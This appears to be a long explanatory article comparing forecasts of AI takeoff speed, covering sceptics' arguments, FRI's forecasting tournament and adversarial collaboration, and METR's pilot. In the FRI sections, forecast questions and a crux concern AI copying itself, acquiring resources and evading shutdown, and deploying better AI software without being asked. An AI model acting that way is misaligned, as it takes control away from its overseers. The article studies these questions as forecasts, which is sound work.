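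In an October post he addressed the idea that millions of automated researchers would overcome any such difficulty. He argues that running more agents in parallel mainly makes them faster at problems they could already solve, and that it helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, notes in an introduction that many people attribute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution to a large swarm of agents.

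A single agent might have found the same proof eventually, so the example doesn't prove Naam wrong. But he may be conceding more than he intends, because a fast takeoff is about speed. A swarm that did ten years of ordinary research in a month would produce one even if it were no cleverer than its members. The bigger obstacle would be the chips and time its experiments need. Naam says he would like more experimental evidence on parallel agents.

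The AI researcher Nathan Lambert holds a similar position with fewer numbers. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He expects repetition and waste to increase as companies add agents and computing power. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he also recalls that the main dangers in the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. He quotes Richard Ngo, who observes that a large part of the AI safety community now plans around an intelligence explosion within a few years.

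Sceptics who show that a true singularity is impossible haven't yet shown that takeoff will be slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from Forethought, finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without that. Suppose each trip takes three months, and the first multiplies AI's ability by two, the second by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. AI's ability never becomes infinite, but after a year it is 1,024 times what it was at the start.

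### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues more broadly in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argues that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain on its own would achieve little.

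Chollet adds that the world already contains systems that improve themselves, such as science, and that their progress doesn't explode. Science produces instruments and computers that help scientists do more science, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet in his view progress has been roughly steady. He expects bottlenecks to keep AI's progress steady too. Unlike the objection about research quality, this one applies even if AI does all the research well.

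Yudkowsky replied that same year that some minds are far more general than others. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet they got people to the Moon, which octopus brains could not do. The comparison with science also has a weakness. The case for an explosion depends on better AI software allowing a company to run more and better automated researchers, whereas better science doesn't produce proportionally more or cleverer scientists. AI systems also start with the benefit of human civilisation, since they learn from its written record.

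Other sceptics make a more modest version of the argument, saying that nobody becomes good at most jobs without doing them and that AI companies have little data on how people do them. On this view, AI could take over AI research and speed it up, but the resulting systems would still be mediocre lawyers or managers until companies had put them to work in those jobs for years. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would extend to fewer kinds of work.

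Patel accepts much of the premise. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he expects progress in AI research to make models better at other things, because methods that work for one task tend to work for others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel thinks automated research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that during that year AI would learn to learn as people do.

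Some evidence suggests that models still have far to go in learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. After 30 attempts they were no better at it. A person would almost certainly improve over 30 games.

This could change soon. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two in his debate with Kokotajlo, told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year. But a system could do that after an enormous amount of training, which wouldn't answer the argument about how little experience a learner needs. A better test would give an AI system and a person the same unfamiliar game and the same few hours to learn it.

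### Limits outside the laboratory

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from adopting those products. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories. AI will likewise spread slowly in hospitals, courts and power grids, partly because mistakes there are dangerous.

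Most of this concerns effects on the economy, so it could hold even if a company's AI became vastly more capable within a year. Hospitals, for example, might go on much as before. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers have to learn from real-world use, as the makers of self-driving cars did over many years of cautious testing. That would slow AI progress itself, at least for abilities that developers can't practise on a computer. This applies less to AI research, because so much of it happens on computers.

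Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck applies to AI companies too. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He therefore predicts that even complete automation of tasks would cause no sudden jump. In Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation still accounted for 0% of the work.

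Narayanan also calls this bottleneck a good thing, because it keeps people in control, and suggests that governments regulate research that runs without people. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast that the bottleneck will last, because if regulators have to protect it, companies can presumably remove it. The professor in China who spoke to Field expected companies to remove it as soon as people slowed the work down. Some judgement may be impossible to hand over to AI, but competition would push companies to try.

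Smith doubts that the speed of takeoff matters as much as people in San Francisco think. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. He may be right about 2040, but an explosion in 2027 would leave governments 13 fewer years to prepare. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not make up for this, because some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, don't depend on businesses adopting AI.

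## Why the forecasts differ

Conference authors surveyed in 2023 and safety leaders surveyed in 2026 answered different questions at different times, and they had different jobs, colleagues and access to new AI systems. Because the groups differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which differences explain a disagreement between their forecasts. Comparisons in which fewer things vary are the most useful.

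### Different questions and different dates

Differences in wording don't seem to cause most of the disagreement, because people who answer the same question still differ widely. In the METR pilot, experts and superforecasters considered the same carefully defined event, a threefold acceleration before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Forethought's five interviewees all imagined the same 900-fold increase in research labour, and their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 times. Wording does have large effects on dates, though. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the answer by 69 years.

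Forecasts also vary with the date of the survey, more so for when AI will reach human level than for how fast progress will be afterwards. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while opinion of the argument about tenfold progress hardly changed. Even people making forecasts at the same time can disagree widely. When Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November 2026, they had the same news, but Kokotajlo gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 more than twice the probability that Erdil did.

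A forecast's date matters more when new evidence concerns the speed of AI progress. Within days of METR's November report, every member of the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than before. A takeoff forecast from early 2026 may therefore be badly out of date, even though the answers from 2016 were still typical in 2023.

### Two attempts to bring opponents together

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies to find out why forecasters disagree, which ordinary surveys don't set out to do. In each, people with opposing views worked on the same questions at the same time. The first study ended shortly before the launch of ChatGPT and the second took place just after GPT-4 came out, so both are old. Both are mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, not how fast it will improve.

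*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had an incentive to persuade each other, but their beliefs hardly converged. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

Some readers attributed the gap to superforecasters not spending enough time on the arguments, and others to experts spending too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI tested both explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the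 chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

The two groups worked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments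 and the public had responded to AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a closing survey in which the sceptics and the concerned group could each state most of the other's best arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments was probably not the main reason they disagreed. However, the sceptics left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

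### A disagreement about speed

Although the study was about risk, several of its questions bear on speed:

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
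| The computing power needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within one month, by 2030 | 2% | 15% |
| An AI system, without being asked, writes and deploys AI software that is better at writing AI software, by 2030 | 2% | 10% |

The groups agreed almost exactly that AI would overtake people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, but they disagreed about what would come next. The sceptics thought that many important tasks might still need people, that AI's physical abilities would probably lag behind, and that it might run short of useful training data. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some concerned participants replied that human-level AI would do AI research faster and more cheaply than people, so that much stronger AI would soon follow.

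The benchmark question comes closest to a forecast of an explosion. At the pace Chan and colleagues use, the computing requirement halves every 4.5 months and takes about two and a half years to fall a hundredfold. A hundredfold fall in one month would require progress about 30 times as fast, at least briefly. One lucky discovery in a single field would be enough, so someone could answer 15% without expecting the pace to last. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself.

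"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" lists four main causes of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Forecasters could agree on the first and still disagree about the other three.

### What would change their minds

The participants and FRI's staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", events whose outcome might change people's estimates of the risk, and everyone made forecasts on the best of them. The event that would bring the two groups' estimates closest together was a finding by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

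Even learning the answer to this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of the reduction comes from cases where METR doesn't find these abilities and the concerned person lowers their estimate a little. If METR did find them, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's.

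The answer to any one question is likely to change forecasts only slightly, partly because a person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could resolve a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Each group expected to learn most from people like themselves. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This can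 be reasonable, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too.

The groups expected to learn much less from events that often dominate public debate. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 and the concerned group gave it 10%, but neither group expected such a success to make it much more worried. AI has since solved famous problems, which helped change Patel's forecast of AI progress, but the participants were forecasting catastrophe.

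The comparison with METR's pilot also suggests that disagreements about speed may be easier to settle than disagreements about risk. In the pilot, a single assumption about AI's research ability removed most of the gap between experts and superforecasters on speed. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups still gave median probabilities of 25% and 1% for catastrophe, even assuming that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown.

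Both comparisons rely on people's predictions of how they would react, which may be wrong. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters, their median estimate was 37%, but it was 17% when they spent about an hour on a later version of the question. Most also expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but shortly afterwards the political response to AI led some of them to lower theirs.

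### Selection, experience and incentives

FRI chose the participants in the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far safety researchers differ from everyone else. Selection affected the tournament less directly. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

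Selection can easily move a group's average, as the few MIRI employees did in Bensinger's survey. It doesn't explain why any individual holds a view, since someone who joins a safety organisation because they fear an intelligence explosion had that fear before joining. It also explains little of the disagreement within a group. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, both made careers in AI safety but argued about takeoff speed for years.

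People's forecasts may come from their experience with recent systems. If so, people inside frontier companies should expect more from AI than outsiders do, and outsiders should move closer to their view after seeing the same evidence. Both predictions have some support. Most of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected current trends to lead to AI that could match them, while academics were divided. When METR published what its staff had found inside Anthropic, several outside forecasters shifted their forecasts towards faster progress.

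At the CSET workshop, one successful machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. In another example, a company employee had used internal AI tools to build about a thousand training environments. Toner and colleagues value such reports because company researchers have "front-row seats", but they warn that personal impressions sometimes mislead. They mention a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases.

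Insiders also disagree with each other, so experience doesn't settle the matter. Forethought's interviewees were all current or former employees of leading AI companies, yet their answers differed more than tenfold. People don't need experience to believe in a fast takeoff either, since Good and Yudkowsky expected one long before anyone had a system that could do AI research.

Professional norms and incentives probably have the most effect on what people say in public. Some of the academics in Field's interviews feared ridicule or lost funding, and Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. Selective sharing could distort the forecasts of even honest outsiders, who depend on what companies choose to release. But company researchers were confident when they spoke anonymously, and FRI's participants still disagreed widely, although the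 published report doesn't name them.

Safety researchers have incentives too. A reader of FRI's summary argued that safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That could make safety researchers slower to give up a frightening forecast. Nobody seems to have tested any of these suspicions directly, for example by asking the same researchers for both public and anonymous forecasts.

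### Precedent and mechanism

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement stems from beliefs about more than AI. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. The concerned group thought precedents were a poor guide to something so new, or thought a better precedent was the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer.

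One participant noticed that one group was multiplying the probabilities of events going badly, while the other was multiplying the probabilities of events going well. Suppose five independent events each have an even chance of going well. The risk of human extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five to go badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go well. Participants could therefore agree on the probability of every event and still reach opposite conclusions about the risk.

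Forecasts of takeoff speed also often start from different kinds of reasoning. Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, all of which took decades or longer to transform economies. Good and Yudkowsky instead reasoned about what a machine that designs better machines would do.

A forecaster's method often doesn't predict the forecast, which suggests that this difference in method isn't the root of the disagreement. Naam reasons from a mechanism, the feedback loop, and concludes that it is much too weak to run away. Many people who reason from the past by extending METR's trend in task length expect AI to automate research soon. In his 2018 essay, Christiano relied on the way technologies normally develop, with slightly worse versions coming first, and still thought an intelligence explosion very likely.

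It is also unclear whether the two groups would reason so differently about other subjects. One reader of FRI's summary suspected that the concerned group trusts long arguments only when the subject is AI. Another thought the group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

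In the tournament's first results, experts and superforecasters did about equally well over all the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much on climate technology. In both areas, experts expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Green hydrogen, for example, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

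### Assumptions about bottlenecks

Different assumptions about bottlenecks seem to explain more of these cases than anything else does. Forethought's interviewees had similar backgrounds and considered the same scenario, but they disagreed about how far researchers could get around a shortage of chips for experiments. In the METR pilot, some superforecasters doubted a threefold acceleration even when they assumed that AI could replace human researchers, so they must have expected something else to hold progress back. In the economic model, changing only the weight given to labour can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

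Bottlenecks can't be the whole explanation, though. In the same pilot, most of the gap disappeared once everyone assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, so much of the disagreement was about whether AI would get that far. Forecasters can also choose assumptions that fit what they already expect, such as a bottleneck if they expect slow progress. Lifland said that the AI Futures Project had used its original takeoff calculation mainly to explain views the team already held.

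The same difficulty arose at the CSET workshop. Participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Kapoor, whose respective colleagues have published opposing accounts of the future. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to extremely advanced AI or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in important areas. Toner and colleagues report "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, despite wide disagreement about how likely it was.

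They concluded that new data might not decide between the camps in advance, because each has a reason to expect that contrary evidence won't last. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast camp expects each one to speed up work on the next. The slow camp replies that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

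The camps also disagree about whether an AI system that excels at AI research would be good at much else. The answer depends partly on how many examples it needs to learn a new task and whether it can practise in a simulation. If it needs years of real-world trial and error, the effects outside AI companies will come later, even if research inside them speeds up enormously.

Workshop participants doubted that evidence would change forecasts, and events since then have only partly proved them right. METR's report changed forecasts, including those of people who had thought hard about takeoff for years. But many of the people who changed their forecasts already took the feedback loop seriously. Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress has sped up but still doubt that the loop will sustain itself.

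### A year in which AI writes the code

A company could hand nearly all its coding to AI in one year and still improve its models only as much as it did the year before. If coding used to take a fifth of the researchers' time and now takes almost none, the same people can do 1.25 times as much research. But if new advances also become harder to find that year, so that each takes 1.25 times as much work, the researchers make no more of them than before.

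A forecaster who expects fast progress would say that AI had prevented a slowdown, because progress would otherwise have fallen to 80% of its old pace. The small gain would not surprise them, because under Amdahl's law most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. In their view, AI has started with coding and will soon design and run the experiments too.

A forecaster who expects slow progress would say that AI had automated the easiest part of research without speeding up progress. Automating coding also can't provide any further gain, because coding already takes no time. If advances become another 1.25 times as hard to find next year and AI takes over nothing else, progress will fall to 80% of its present pace.

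The two forecasters agree on every number for the year but make opposite predictions for the next. Each could also have explained a result that seemed to contradict their view. The forecaster who expects slow progress could have attributed a doubling to a one-off benefit from good new tools, and the one who expects fast progress could have blamed a fall on a temporary shortage of chips.

The pace of progress alone therefore can't show which camp is right, but a record of how researchers now spend their time might. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks companies hand over to AI and whether people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. They rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to setting a direction. If AI had moved from coding to choosing experiments by the end of the following year, the slow camp would have to explain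 why the barrier it expected had not appeared, while the fast camp would have to explain the delay if AI was still only writing code. In January 2026, however, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting a direction, and they warned that signs of progress in those skills might come only shortly before full automation.
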